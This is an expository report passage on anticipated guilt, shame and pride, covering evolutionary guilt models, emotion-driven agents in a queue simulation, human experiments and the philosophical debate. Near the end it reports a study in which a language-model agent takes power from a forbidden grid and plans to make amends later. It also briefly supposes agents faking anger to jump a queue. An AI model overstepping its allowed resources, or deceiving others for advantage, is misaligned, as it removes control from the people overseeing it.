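*A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games* (Cartwright, 2019) reviews the evidence and compares guilt aversion with a model in which people follow an internalised norm. The experiments are consistent with guilt aversion, but Cartwright finds it difficult to tell the two models apart. An internalised norm is close to what the Turin papers call a value, so a designer who wants an agent to behave like the players in these games cannot yet use their choices to choose between the two models. Perhaps the safest reading is that most people bring some standard of fairness or honesty to the game, and that some also adjust to what their partner expects, especially if they encouraged that expectation.

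### Whether guilty agents survive

Guilt costs Bob 4 dollars whenever it stops him from cheating. In a population where successful strategies spread, a tendency that loses money should disappear unless it also brings some benefit. Evolutionary game theory studies this with models in which strategies play against each other and those with higher payoffs become more common.

In these models, guilt usually comes after the act. An agent defects, or takes advantage of its partner, then incurs a cost for it and behaves better. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) compares two kinds of guilt. An agent with non-social guilt makes amends whatever its partner is like. An agent with social guilt makes amends only if its partner also does so for its own defections, and it incurs an extra social cost to find out.

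An invented example shows what this difference does. Two agents meet for ten rounds. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The population contains three strategies:

- Defectors defect in every round and never feel guilty.
- Penitents have non-social guilt. They defect in the first round, pay 2 for their guilt, and cooperate in the other nine.
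- Cautious penitents have social guilt. They defect in the first round and pay 1 to learn whether the partner feels guilty too. If it does, they pay 2 and cooperate from then on. Otherwise they go on defecting.

Each row shows what a strategy earns over the ten rounds against each kind of partner:

| | Against a defector | Against a penitent | Against a cautious penitent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 10 | 37 | 10 |
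| Penitent | −1 | 26 | 26 |
| Cautious penitent | 9 | 25 | 25 |

Penitents do well among themselves, but a single defector among them earns 37 to their 26, so defectors take over. Cautious penitents are much harder to exploit, since a defector among them earns only 10 while they earn 25 from each other. They can spread through a population of defectors once they make up more than one sixteenth of it, because their gains from meeting each other then outweigh the point they lose on every defector.

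Against guilty partners, cautious penitents earn one point less than simple penitents, because they lose that point by checking a partner who would have made amends anyway. Where there are no defectors, simple penitents therefore replace cautious ones. Once simple penitents make up about 59% of the population, a newly arrived defector earns more than either type, and the good behaviour breaks down.

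*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* reports that when any agent can meet any other, cooperation thrives only if the tendency to make amends is mutual. But it also reports that non-social guilt has the advantage over social guilt in direct competition.

*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* reports that guilt and cooperation prevail over a much wider range of guilt costs and social costs when agents meet only their neighbours in a network. Non-social guilt can also survive, because guilty agents form clusters and mostly meet each other. This works best in scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many connections and most have few, and less well on a square grid. In the invented example, a defector with four penitent neighbours earns an average of 37 per neighbour. If two of those neighbours copy it, it has fewer penitents to exploit, and its average falls to 23.5, which is less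 than the 26 that penitents earn inside a cluster.

A cautious penitent also has to tell who really feels guilty. An agent that gave up the 2 points, appeared sorry, and then defected in all nine remaining rounds would earn 35 against a cautious penitent, more than any honest strategy in the table earns against it. If cautious penitents went back to defecting as soon as somebody exploited them, the faker could exploit them only once and would earn 11. Social guilt in a population with fakers therefore requires agents to remember what their partners did after apologising.

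These models offer little evidence on whether an agent should foresee guilt when it chooses. The penitents are more like the repaired version of Max, who steals a candy and then replaces it, than the Max who leaves the candy alone because he expects to feel bad. An agent that foresaw its guilt could skip the first defection and save the 2 points, and two such agents would earn 30 from each other. But a defector would earn 40 from such an agent, even more than from a penitent, so the agent would still need to check whom it was dealing with.

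### Disapproval in a queue

Mary's anger at Charlie can also work as a punishment. In *Noe*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) built belief-desire-intention agents that punish each other only by expressing emotions, and tested whether this was enough to keep order in a queue.

The simulation has 400 agents that move between their homes and a grocery store. An agent's health starts at up to 100 and falls by 1 at each step. The agent eats to restore it and dies if it reaches 0. The store serves eight customers per step, so the others line up outside. The only norm is to wait one's turn, but an agent can cut in line to get food sooner, which makes everyone behind it wait longer.

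Witnesses direct negative emotions at an agent that pushes in and positive ones at those who wait. Each emotion is a number that lasts two steps, and the numbers from several witnesses are added together. An agent that receives negative emotions responds with a negative emotion towards itself, which Tzeng and colleagues interpret as shame or guilt. In their table of payoffs, obeying the norm, together with the positive emotion, is worth 1, violating it, together with the negative emotion, is worth −1, and dying is worth −500. On these figures alone, waiting is worth 2 points more than pushing in, so an agent should push in only if this cuts its risk of death by more than 0.4 percentage points.

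Emotions also affect the choice directly. The agent multiplies the outcome it expects from each action by a factor that depends on the emotions around it, on the grounds that people in a bad mood or among hostile people overestimate the harm that may follow. The Turin formulas leave out immediate emotions like these.

Tzeng and colleagues compared four societies. Obedient agents always wait. Anarchic agents push in whenever they cannot get food. Sanctioning agents reward and punish each other directly and learn from experience, but have no emotions. Noe agents learn from experience too, take account of their own and others' emotions, and estimate what will happen if they obey or violate the norm. Each simulation ran for 3,000 steps, and the results are averages of ten runs:

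| Society | Norm followed | Deaths | Average health | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always | 55.3 | 79.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.5 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.0 | 8.95 |

The Noe agents adopted the norm within about 100 steps, whereas the sanctioning agents took about 1,500. The sanctioning society also had the most deaths, twice as many as the society where hardly any agents waited. Some of its agents learned to wait sooner than others, and they starved in the queue because those that had not yet learned kept pushing in ahead of them. The agents that waited were like penitents among defectors. The survivors were in good health and had short waits only because far fewer agents were left to share the food.

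Tzeng and colleagues conclude that sanctions enforce norms better when combined with emotions. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the Noe agents have emotions and also consider the possible consequences of an action, including death, while the sanctioning agents do neither. Tzeng and colleagues attribute the deaths in the sanctioning society partly to its agents' failure to consider consequences. A fifth society, whose agents foresaw starvation but had no emotions, would have separated the two explanations.

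Agents in the obedient society, which had no emotions and followed one fixed rule, waited exactly as long as the Noe agents and suffered only 1.3 more deaths out of 400. In this queue, emotions could at most make agents behave as if they had been obedient from the start. That would still be useful where a designer can't force every agent to obey, as when agents from different makers share a system. But Noe agents always express what they feel and always read each other correctly. Among agents from different makers, some might display anger at an innocent rival to get ahead of it in the queue.

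## Whether people choose by expected pride and shame

The agents in the queue waited their turn partly because their programmers had made them react to disapproval. Researchers have to infer the formula people use from what they say they would do and feel, and sometimes from what they do. In 2014, Battaglino and Damiano asked people about the stories of Wallace, Tom and Mark to compare the Turin model with human judgement.

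### Three stories on a website

Battaglino and Damiano recruited 42 Italians aged 23 to 65, who took part online and pretended to be in an acting class. For each story, they read a short summary and looked at a picture showing how much each of two values mattered to the main character. They then chose one of two actions in the character's place and picked the emotions that went with it.

Their actions matched the model's 81% of the time. At the end, participants also reported which value in each pair they themselves preferred, and this made little difference:

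| Story | Model's choice | Match, own ranking same as the character's | Match, own ranking different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Hand over the key | 69% | 64% |
| Tom | Humiliate Pier | 82% | 81% |
| Mark | Stay in New York | 100% | 97% |

Guessing would have matched the model half the time, so the participants took the characters' values into account. But they could have done this without thinking about feelings. In all three stories, the model's choice protects the value that the character ranks higher: loyalty for Wallace, justice for Tom and happiness for Mark. A participant who looked at the picture and picked the more important value would have matched the model every time.

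The emotions they picked are a better test of the model, and here the agreement is weaker:

| Story | Emotions the model predicts | Other common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Shame 47% | Pride 26%, remorse 23% |
| Tom (those who chose revenge) | Gratification 27%, pride 26%, joy 21%, shame 14% | Reproach 25%, anger 15% |
| Mark | Joy 45%, distress 31%, shame 26%, remorse 23% | Hope 33%, fear 23%, gratification 21% |

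Battaglino and Damiano conclude that the participants agreed with the model. That seems generous, since no emotion the model predicted was picked by more than half of them. The percentages understate the agreement somewhat, because a participant who picked remorse for Wallace may have thought it covered shame. But Tom's story is harder to reconcile with the model, which gives him 8.5 of pride and 7.5 of shame, while nearly twice as many participants picked pride as picked shame. Most people who imagined taking revenge on a bully apparently didn't expect to be ashamed of it.

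The model does not account for the pride in Wallace's story because, as mentioned earlier, it does not include pride in keeping a value that nobody has yet broken. Participants who refused to hand over the key were more likely to pick pride than those who handed it over. One participant was proud of having been loyal to the uncle, although the designers had not given Wallace loyalty as a value.

Participants also picked remorse for Wallace, while the model predicts only shame because he loses no private goal. One participant said the remorse was for betraying the uncle. Battaglino and Damiano suggest that people may have a general goal of not violating their own standards. But if the agent had such a goal, every shameful act would violate it, so the agent could never feel shame without remorse.

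After each story, the website showed participants the model's answer and gave them a score for matching it. Everyone read the stories in the same order. The share of participants who matched the model rose from about two thirds in the first story to nearly all in the third, perhaps because they had learned to predict the model's answers. Battaglino and Damiano acknowledge that participants may have adjusted to the task, and recommend a random order for future experiments.

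The experiment also left half of the formula untested, because every plan was certain to succeed and required the same effort. It doesn't show whether people expect less shame from a theft that will probably fail, or from one that takes more effort. Battaglino and Damiano planned to vary both in a larger study.

### Feelings now and feelings later

Psychologists have argued about the same issue without the formulas. In *How Emotion Shapes Behavior*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) reject the simplest theory of what emotions are mainly for, which is that they cause behaviour directly, as when fear makes people flee or anger makes them fight. They argue that many emotions lead to no action, that much of the apparent evidence for direct effects is misleading, and that emotions can cause harm when they do drive behaviour directly.

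They illustrate their alternative with someone who meets a dangerous animal in a meadow. Conscious fear, with a pounding heart, takes at least seconds to develop, and anyone who waited for it would probably be eaten. The person runs because of a much faster and simpler reaction, a feeling that the animal is bad, which arises in perhaps a tenth of a second. The fear comes later, and the person learns from it. The next time they think of crossing the same meadow, a quick bad feeling comes up in time to stop them.

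On this theory, shame would have most of its effect after the act. If Max stole the candy, his shame would make him go over what he had done, and the next time he saw Mary's bag, a twinge would remind him how the theft had turned out. People also learn to predict such outcomes and choose actions that lead to the feelings they prefer. This part of the theory is closest to the Turin model. But the Turin agent only predicts shame. Its expected shame comes from a number the designer set, and an earlier theft changes that number only under the 2015 coping rule, which lowers it.

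*How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (DeWall et al., 2016) compared the two theories by counting statistical tests in published research. Only 22% of the many tests of whether a current emotion affected behaviour or judgement were significant, compared with 87% of the few tests of anticipated emotion. DeWall had helped develop the theory that these results favoured.

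The gap is large, but a count of significant results is a crude measure. If a current emotion shifted behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a small effect, an experiment with 70 people in each of two groups would detect it only about 22% of the time. If current emotions had no effect, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The 22% of tests that were significant for current emotions could therefore reflect many small effects that most studies were too small to find. The 87% for expected emotions comes from few tests. If these were like most of the studies described below, many asked people to report both their expected feelings and their intentions, which makes a link easier to find.

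Some experiments do find effects of immediate emotions, such as the one described earlier in which students paid a fine after writing about guilt. In *Do not play God*, Mancini and Mancini (2015) studied 75 trainees at a school of cognitive therapy in Rome. One group read stories about guilt over breaking a moral rule, another read about guilt over failing to help a victim, and a third wrote about a time they had been proud. All of them then made decisions for other people. In one case, Anna had to propose how to split an inheritance with her brother Marco, and offered him 40%. The participant could accept on Marco's behalf or refuse, which would leave both siblings with nothing.

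Participants who felt guilty about breaking a rule accepted more of the moderately unfair offers (30% or 40%) than proud participants did, although the groups did not differ in how fair they thought the offers were. Mancini and Mancini suggest that this kind of guilt makes people feel unworthy to interfere, whereas pride makes them feel entitled to put things right. If so, a guilty person may leave an injustice uncorrected without caring any less about justice.

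However, the inheritance was imaginary. Mancini and Mancini also moved ten participants into different groups according to which emotion had risen the most, so the final groups were no longer random. Perhaps people who are easily made to feel guilty also tend to accept what they are offered.

A Turin agent could not be affected in this way, because the emotions it stores after one act do not influence how it scores its next plans. Human pride may have such an influence. In *Experiences of pride, not guilt, predict pro-environmental behavior*, Bissing-Olson, Fielding and Iyer (2016) had 96 students record their environmentally friendly behaviour, and their pride and guilt about it, four times a day for three days. Students who felt proud at one point reported more such behaviour later, but only if they thought their peers behaved this way too. Guilt did not predict later behaviour. The finding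 about pride fits the idea of emotion as feedback, but the researchers measured pride rather than inducing it, so something else may have caused both the pride and the behaviour.

### Reminding people of pride or guilt

To find out whether an expected emotion changes a decision, researchers have to change what people expect. Schneider, Zaval and colleagues (2017) tried to do this with 987 Americans recruited online in *The influence of anticipated pride and guilt on pro-environmental decision making*. Some participants thought about the pride they might feel after an environmentally friendly choice, others thought about the guilt they might feel after an unfriendly one, and a control group did neither. The pride and guilt groups either saw a one-sentence reminder on the screen, rated their imagined feelings about five choices, or wrote a short essay about a real decision they would soon face.

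Everyone then made five decisions. They first chose between a sofa made of sustainable bamboo fabric, available only in dated styles, and a more modern one made with bleaches and synthetic fabrics. Next, they could add up to 14 green amenities to an imaginary apartment for $3 a month each. They also rated how likely they were to buy a green product in the next month and how often they intended to do things like unplug chargers at night. Finally, they decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to a tree-planting charity.

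| Decision | Pride | Control | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the green sofa | 60% | 59% | 49% |
| Green amenities (0 to 14) | 5.25 | 5.14 | 4.72 |
| Likely to buy a green product (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.75 | 4.58 |
| Intended green habits (1 to 6) | 4.32 | 4.25 | 4.13 |
| Donation (up to $10) | $2.88 | $2.47 | $2.79 |

The pride group made significantly greener choices than the guilt group in the first four rows, which is the result the study is known for. But in all four rows, the control group was closer to the pride group than to the guilt group, and did not differ significantly from either. If the reminders had any effect, the guilt reminder may have put people off more than the pride reminder encouraged them. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people resist being told to feel bad about themselves.

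In the last row, the only one with real money, the pride and guilt groups gave almost the same amount, and both gave slightly more than the control group. But the researchers paid the bonus to only one participant, drawn at random, so promising 3 dollars cost a participant about a third of a cent on average.

The reminders also changed people's expectations only a little. On average, the pride group rated their anticipated pride at 4.13, against 3.59 in the guilt group, and the guilt group rated their anticipated guilt at 2.51, against 2.13 in the pride group. Even if people relied heavily on such expectations, differences this small would hardly change their choices. A stranger's warning that one might feel guilty also differs from Boo's own thought that she would be ashamed of stealing, so the experiment is better evidence about campaign messages than about conscience.

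Other environmental research doesn't show that pride is more strongly linked to behaviour than guilt. Shipley and van Riper (2022), in *Pride and guilt predict pro-environmental behavior*, combined the results of many studies. In the experiments, the average correlation with environmentally friendly behaviour was 0.17 for pride and 0.26 for guilt. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in behaviour that each emotion accounted for, about 3% for pride and 7% for guilt. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not. The analysis covers both felt and anticipated emotions, and counts intentions as well as reported and observed behaviour.

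Sintov and Hurst argue from their experiments in *Guilt consistently motivates pro-environmental outcomes while pride depends on context* (2022) that guilt is the more reliable motive. They argue that pride works only in some cases, such as when people think of a single past decision to support a company, but not when they think of their lifestyle as a whole. However, Peng, Huang and colleagues began their meta-analysis of 26 studies of guilt appeals, *When guilt works* (2023), because earlier findings disagreed on the size and even the direction of the effects.

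In research on vaccination, measuring expected regret and trying to use it to influence people have given different results. *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination by focusing on anticipated affect* reviews nine surveys that asked people how much they would regret not getting vaccinated. In eight of them, those who expected more regret were more willing to be vaccinated. The one study in the review that tried to use this regret to influence willingness found no significant effect. One unsuccessful attempt doesn't prove much, but the surveys alone would have suggested that it should work.

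### Students who might cheat

Max's choice is more like academic cheating than buying a sofa, because a student who cheats also gains something by being dishonest. Curtis (2023), in *Guilt, Shame and Academic Misconduct*, surveyed 459 students, most of them Australian, about eight kinds of misconduct, such as copying a sentence from an article and naming the author but leaving out the quotation marks. For each kind, students rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to do it, how guilty they would feel if they got away with it, and how ashamed they would feel if their teacher caught them.

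On average, they expected 67 points of guilt and 80 of shame, and rated their likelihood of misconduct at about 20. The more guilt or shame they expected, the less they intended to cheat, with correlations of −0.61 for guilt and −0.53 for shame. Curtis interprets these findings using a theory from criminology in which people weigh the benefits of a wrong act against its risks and drawbacks, including feeling bad. This is much the same calculation as the Turin score.

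Curtis's two questions separate a private feeling from a public one, which is not how this report has distinguished guilt from shame. The questions correspond more closely to the two numbers in the 2013 formula, the agent's own priority for a value (*r*) and how far its society shares that value (*d*). Students who expected a lot of guilt usually expected a lot of shame too (a correlation of 0.75). A calculation from the published correlations, holding the other feeling constant, gives −0.38 for guilt and −0.14 for shame. How students would feel if nobody found out therefore seems to matter more than how they would feel if caught.

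There are two reasons for caution here. Many students rated their expected shame near the top of the scale, and ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The prospect of being caught may also deter nearly everyone to some degree, while guilt may separate those who would cheat unseen from those who wouldn't. Curtis thinks both feelings matter and recommends that universities encourage honesty and detect cheating.

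A correlation cannot show that expected guilt holds students back. Curtis suggests that how much students value academic integrity may influence both the guilt and the shame they expect. If so, that value could also be what makes them less willing to cheat. Similarly, in a survey of a hundred Turin agents with different priorities for honesty, those that expected more shame would steal less often. This would be true even if the agents chose by their priorities alone, as long as they could still report what they would feel.

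General tendencies to feel guilt or shame predicted intentions less well than the feelings students expected about particular acts, with correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4. Curtis reports mixed results from earlier studies of such tendencies. One found less cheating among students prone to guilt but not among those prone to shame, and others found that impulsiveness or blaming someone else mattered more. One would expect this if people judge each act separately, as the Turin agents do.

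By contrast, students inclined to withdraw from people after something shameful were somewhat more willing to cheat, once Curtis had controlled for the guilt and shame they expected. He suggests that they count on being able to escape the shame. If so, the deterrent would depend on how long a person expects to feel ashamed as well as how strongly, but the Turin formula includes only strength.

Expected feelings may matter most to people who have trouble controlling themselves. Schön and Daseking (2024), in *Do Moral Emotions Interact with Self-Control and Unstructured Socializing*, surveyed 169 adolescents in Germany and Switzerland. They read about six moral conflicts, such as whether to take someone's ticket, and rated how good or bad they would feel after making the selfish choice. Low self-control was less closely linked to rule-breaking among those who expected to feel bad. But unsupervised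 time with friends was more closely linked to rule-breaking among those generally prone to guilt or shame, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. The sample was small, and all the rule-breaking was self-reported.

Neither study observed anyone cheating or breaking a rule. Curtis defends this by pointing out that intentions usually predict behaviour well, and that people may hide what they have done. But an intention is partly a prediction of one's own behaviour, and such predictions can be badly wrong.

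### Predicted and actual cheating

In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) compared how much people predicted they would cheat with how much people cheated. They randomly assigned 67 students in Toronto to three groups. The first group took a test of 15 simple but tedious sums and would earn 5 dollars for getting at least 10 right. The experimenters told them that a glitch made the answer appear if they pressed the space bar, and the students believed that nobody would know if they did. The second group looked at the same sums one by one and predicted whether they would reveal each answer in that situation. The third group took the test without any way to cheat.

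The forecasters predicted that they would cheat on 4.82 sums on average, but the students who had the chance cheated on 0.96, about a fifth as many.

Throughout the experiment, sensors recorded the students' bodily reactions, although a message on the screen had told them that the recording was over. The table shows the average change from a period of rest:

| Measure | Could cheat | Predicted | Could not cheat |
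|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the heart ejects blood (shorter means stronger beats) | −9.50 ms | −2.40 ms | −2.42 ms |
| Variation of heart rate with breathing | +0.36 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Bursts of sweating on the palm | +2.33 | +0.20 | +1.26 |

Students who could cheat reacted more strongly than the forecasters on all three measures. The third group also did the sums, to test whether the sums alone had caused this difference. They had not caused it on the two heart measures, but the two groups that did the sums did not differ significantly in sweating.

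Teper and colleagues conclude that a real temptation brings emotions that people don't feel when they imagine it, and that these emotions kept the students honest. In their statistical model, accounting for heart-rate variation and sweating shrank the gap between predicted and actual cheating from 5.59 to 1.34 sums. That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from fewer than 40 students. The emotion also can't be identified from the sensor data, and may have been guilt or fear that the experimenters would find out.

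The evidence for the gap looks stronger than the evidence for its explanation. A pilot study with about three times as many people found a difference of almost the same size. According to one footnote, the gap was still significant after students with faulty recordings were excluded, but the figures printed there (F = 1.84, *p* ≥ 0.05) would mean the opposite. This may be a misprint.

In a follow-up, *Errors in Moral Forecasting* (2015), forecasters who received false feedback that they were highly physiologically aroused made predictions closer to how people really behaved. In a second study, forecasters who attributed their arousal to something unrelated predicted more cheating. In a third, people who were more aware of their emotions predicted less. People who notice a strong reaction seem to treat it as information about what they would do. This is better evidence than the first experiment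 for a link between emotion and forecasts, but it doesn't establish that the same reactions stop people from cheating.

Other work has found that people behaved less morally than they had forecast, as Teper points out in a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, *Are We More—or Less—Moral Than We Think?* She and her colleagues think that immediate emotions can lead people to behave either better or worse than they expect. A student alone with a dull test and 5 dollars at stake may feel mostly uneasy about cheating, while Max, with the candy in front of him, may feel mostly hunger.

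### Agents that rely on forecasts

The Turin agent chooses entirely by forecast, so the students' mistake would matter a great deal to it. In the usual example, the candy is worth 8 and honesty 7, and Max asks for the candy because asking scores 2.0 and stealing 0.45. If he foresees only half of the shame he would feel, honesty enters the formula as 3.5 and stealing scores 0.9 × (8 − 3.5) / 2 = 2.025, so he decides to steal.

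A person in Max's place might still stop with a hand on Mary's bag, as many of the students apparently did at the space bar, but Max would carry on because he doesn't score his plan again once he has started. A designer could have the program rescore the plan before each step and give honesty more weight when the dishonest act is next. But if the program also gave the candy more weight once it was within reach, rescoring could make an honest agent dishonest.

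An artificial agent doesn't have to mispredict its own behaviour as people do. If it uses the same formula to predict its choice as to make it, its prediction will be right as long as the situation is as expected. The error is more likely to come from the designer, who might set the priority of honesty by asking people how ashamed they would be of stealing, or whether they would steal at all. If they answer like the forecasters in Toronto, the agent will be less honest than the people it imitates. Watching what people do would be safer, though it takes much longer.

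### Pride for helping, shame for harming

Whether pride or shame is the better guide seems to depend on the act. Schneider and colleagues describe a study in which Krettenauer and Johnston asked adolescents how they would feel in various moral situations. The adolescents expected more pride from doing something good than from resisting the temptation to do something bad. They also expected to feel worse about doing something bad than about failing to do something good. Later research found the same pattern in other cultures.

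The Turin model has this pattern in an extreme form. It is right about which feelings are stronger, but it sets the weaker ones (Boo's pride at leaving the candy alone and Max's shame at walking past the robbery) to zero.

On this evidence, expected pride is probably more useful when people are choosing between helping and not bothering, as in most of the environmental decisions. Expected guilt or shame is more likely to restrain theft and cheating. Both conclusions are tentative. The environmental experiments disagree about which emotion is stronger, and most of them are about guilt, not shame. The cheating surveys did not manipulate anything, and Teper and colleagues watched real cheating but did not identify the emotion. None of the experiments described here changed how ashamed people expected to be and then observed whether they did something wrong, which would be the most useful test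 of the Turin formula. The trust games come closest because they involve real money and other people's expectations, but they test guilt about disappointing someone.

We can be more confident that the weaker feelings should count for something, because they can decide a close choice. Suppose that honesty has a priority of 7, the ice cream is worth 4, and Max must give it up to stop the robber. With one certain action per plan, stopping the robber scores 7 − 4 = 3 and buying the ice cream scores 4, so Max walks past the old lady. If he expected even 2 points of shame for ignoring her, buying the ice cream would score 2, and he would stop to help.

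## Whether avoiding shame is a good reason to act well

Two points of expected shame are enough to make Max give up his ice cream and help the old lady. But if he helps only to avoid feeling bad, he seems to be acting for his own comfort, and she merely happens to benefit. Similarly, if Boo leaves Mary's candy alone to spare herself shame, she may be no less selfish than Charlie, who takes it because he is hungry.

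### Concern for one's own virtue

Bernard Williams (1976), in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, examines a related charge. Suppose killers tell someone that unless he shoots one man, somebody else will shoot that man and several others. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would want him to shoot. If he refuses, they may accuse him of caring more about keeping his hands clean than about the people who will die.

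Williams accepts that some people who refuse are self-indulgent in this way, but denies that all of them are. For him the fault lies in a particular motive. A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys having expressed it. Similarly, a man may do harm out of love for Isolde, or to live up to his image of himself as a great Tristan. Utilitarians can have the same fault. One who abandons someone who depends on him, for the general welfare, may care mostly about being a good utilitarian.

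By this test, Boo is self-indulgent if she thinks "I'm far too honest for that" and enjoys the thought, but not if she thinks "that's Mary's candy". The Turin agent cannot be self-indulgent in this way, because it has no representation of its own character. It checks whether a plan violates honesty and how much honesty matters. The driver in Taverner and colleagues' model is easier to accuse of self-indulgence, since it keeps to the speed limit mainly for the sake of its self-image.

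A person who avoids shame may also simply be afraid of it. Williams discusses people who say that evil may happen, but "not through me". He argues that these words express no motive in themselves, so the speaker must have some other reason for refusing, which could be fear. He remarks that frightened people would often prefer to be able to do what they fear doing, though he is less sure that this is true of people who fear moral pollution. But if only the prospect of shame stops Boo from stealing the candy, she should welcome a way to steal it without feeling ashamed.

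### A pill against shame

Elster (1998), in *Emotions and Economic Theory*, argues that if guilt were only a cost, people would buy a pill to remove it. The argument applies equally to shame. Suppose that a pill lowers the priority of honesty from 7 to 0, and that Max can take it before he steals the candy and eats it, which makes three actions in all. The candy is still worth 8, and stealing still works nine times out of ten. The table scores his plans in two ways, first by the shame he will feel afterwards and then by the priority honesty has when he chooses:

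| Plan | Actions | Score by later feelings | Score by present priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Steal | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Take the pill, then steal | 3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

An agent that forecasts its later feelings takes the pill, because it expects all of the joy and none of the shame. The Turin agent asks instead, because its formula uses the priority honesty has now. The theft still violates a value worth 7, and the pill only adds a step. Both agents make the same choices under the repaired formula, where the forecasting agent scores the pill plan at 5.7, the Turin agent scores it at −1.3, and both score asking at 3.0.

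The pill is most useful to agents that care about honesty. Charlie, whose priority for honesty is 1, scores 3.15 for stealing without it, so he has no reason to take it. A forecasting agent gains from the extra step of taking the pill only if its priority for honesty is above about 2.7. Above about 3.6, an agent that would have asked without the pill takes it and steals. The choice also depends on how easy the pill is to get. If Max had to fetch it from the chemist first, the plan would take four actions and score 1.8, and he would ask instead.

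Someone who thinks of shame as a penalty could reply that taking the pill is itself shameful. If it brought Max 2 points of shame, weighted like the rest, the plan would score 0.9 × (8 − 2) / 3 = 1.8, and he would refuse. But a stronger pill could remove that shame too, returning the score to 2.4. A person who turns down even the stronger pill must have some reason besides sparing himself a feeling, presumably that Mary would still lose her candy.

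In *Temptation and Guilt*, Noor and Ren (2022) build an economic model around this kind of refusal. In their example, a man sees a charity collector ahead, expects to refuse and feel guilty, and crosses the road. Crossing also makes him feel guilty, because it goes against the same wish to be charitable. If he thought it right to spare himself the guilt, crossing would not trouble him. He would presumably also think it right to commit to something slightly worse than refusing, as long as it kept him away from the collector, which seems absurd.

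Noor and Ren therefore treat the avoidance of guilt as a temptation. Their agent judges a situation by how good its eventual choice will be and by how much self-control the choice will take. If *u* measures how good an option is by the agent's own standards and *v* how tempting it is, the situation is worth

$$\max_x\Big[u(x)-\big(\max_y v(y)-v(x)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose asking has a *u* of 7 and a *v* of 2, while stealing has a *u* of 0 and a *v* of 10. Asking is worth 7 − (10 − 2) = −1 and stealing is worth 0, so Max steals, and the situation is worth 0 to him. If he could only steal, he would have no honest alternative to feel guilty about, but the situation would still be worth 0. By his own standards, he gains nothing by escaping the guilt, although escaping it may tempt him strongly.

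The model can fit the same behaviour as a model that treats guilt as a harm, but it leads to different advice. Earlier researchers found that people used a "do not disturb" option to avoid door-to-door collectors, and concluded that the visits made people worse off. Noor and Ren suggest that the visits might instead help people live up to their own standards, though they leave open which explanation is right. They propose looking at decisions that people make well in advance, when temptation is weaker. For example, Max's answer about the pill would be more informative if he gave it a week before he saw the candy than if he gave it with Mary's bag open in front of him.

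Some language models that expected to feel guilty about an act have planned to make amends rather than avoid the act. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), an agent running on Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from 2024, finds a shared battery empty and decides to take power from a forbidden grid. It writes that it will feel guilty and plans to make up for this by using the power to help others later. The paper reports that agents stopped planning amends in advance when guilt came only after the violation, and argues that this deters them better. But guilt that an agent does not foresee cannot deter its first violation. It would be better for the agent to recognize beforehand what is wrong with the act than to feel unexpected guilt afterward.

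### A cost or a perception

Elster's pill example separates two ways of understanding expected shame. It can be a bad feeling that the agent acts to avoid, or a perception that the agent is about to violate something of value.

Battaglino and colleagues describe their agent in the first way, calling a plan's score an "emotional reward" and citing Damasio for the idea that the desire for positive emotions is one of the strongest forces behind behaviour. But an agent whose goal was the reward would take the pill, and their agent refuses it. Renaming "shame" to "value violated" in its program would not change any of its choices, so the charge that it acts for its own comfort applies more to their description of the agent than to its behaviour.

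Economists who write about guilt usually treat it as a payoff. *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2007) counts the pleasure of virtue and the pain of guilt as part of the social welfare that a moral system should maximise, and subtracts the resources used to teach people to have these feelings. *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame* (Ayres, Bankman and Hemel, 2025) applies the same thinking to legislation. About half of New York's bus riders do not pay the fare. The city could punish them more severely, or it could reduce their guilt by dropping the rule that they must pay.

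Dropping the fare differs from taking a pill, however, because a passenger on a free bus does nothing wrong by not paying, whereas the pill removes only the guilt. Ayres and colleagues distinguish guilt that depends on a law from guilt that people would feel without one. Repealing the law against theft would do little to relieve the guilt of a thief who thought stealing was wrong even if it were legal.

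The payoff reading is right that shame hurts and that this matters. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue point out that when guilt fails to restrain people, they suffer the guilt as well as the consequences of what they did. A dieter who gives in feels ashamed while eating and still faces the consequences of overeating. Where shame restrains nobody, there is a good case for having less of it. But the main weakness of the payoff reading is that it cannot explain why an honest person would refuse a cheap pill that effectively removed shame.

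For the perception reading, Battaglino and colleagues quote the philosopher Susan Stark, who reports an argument that people cannot perceive moral matters fully and accurately without emotional engagement. Christine Tappolet defends a view of this kind in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), which compares emotions to sensory experiences. A person can fear a spider she knows is harmless, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. If shame works like this, Boo's discomfort at the thought of stealing is an experience of the theft as shameful. Taking the pill would then remove the discomfort without making the theft any less shameful.

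The main objection is that people need reasons for their emotions but not for what they see. Nobody has to justify seeing that the grass is green, but if Boo is ashamed, Mary can ask why and find fault with the answer. Boo's answer will also mention something she already knew, such as whose candy it is, so her shame looks like a response to a value she had already recognised. Defenders can point to cases where the feeling comes first, such as when someone feels uneasy about a plan and only later works out what is wrong with it. Such unease can be mistaken, but it is worth having if it sometimes helps people notice what they missed when deliberating.

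The Turin agent never has this kind of unease, because it calculates shame only from violations of the values on its designer's list. It identifies a violation first, and shame then measures how much that violation matters. Stark's argument would support a more ambitious agent that could feel uneasy about robbing a starving child even though nobody had given it kindness as a value.

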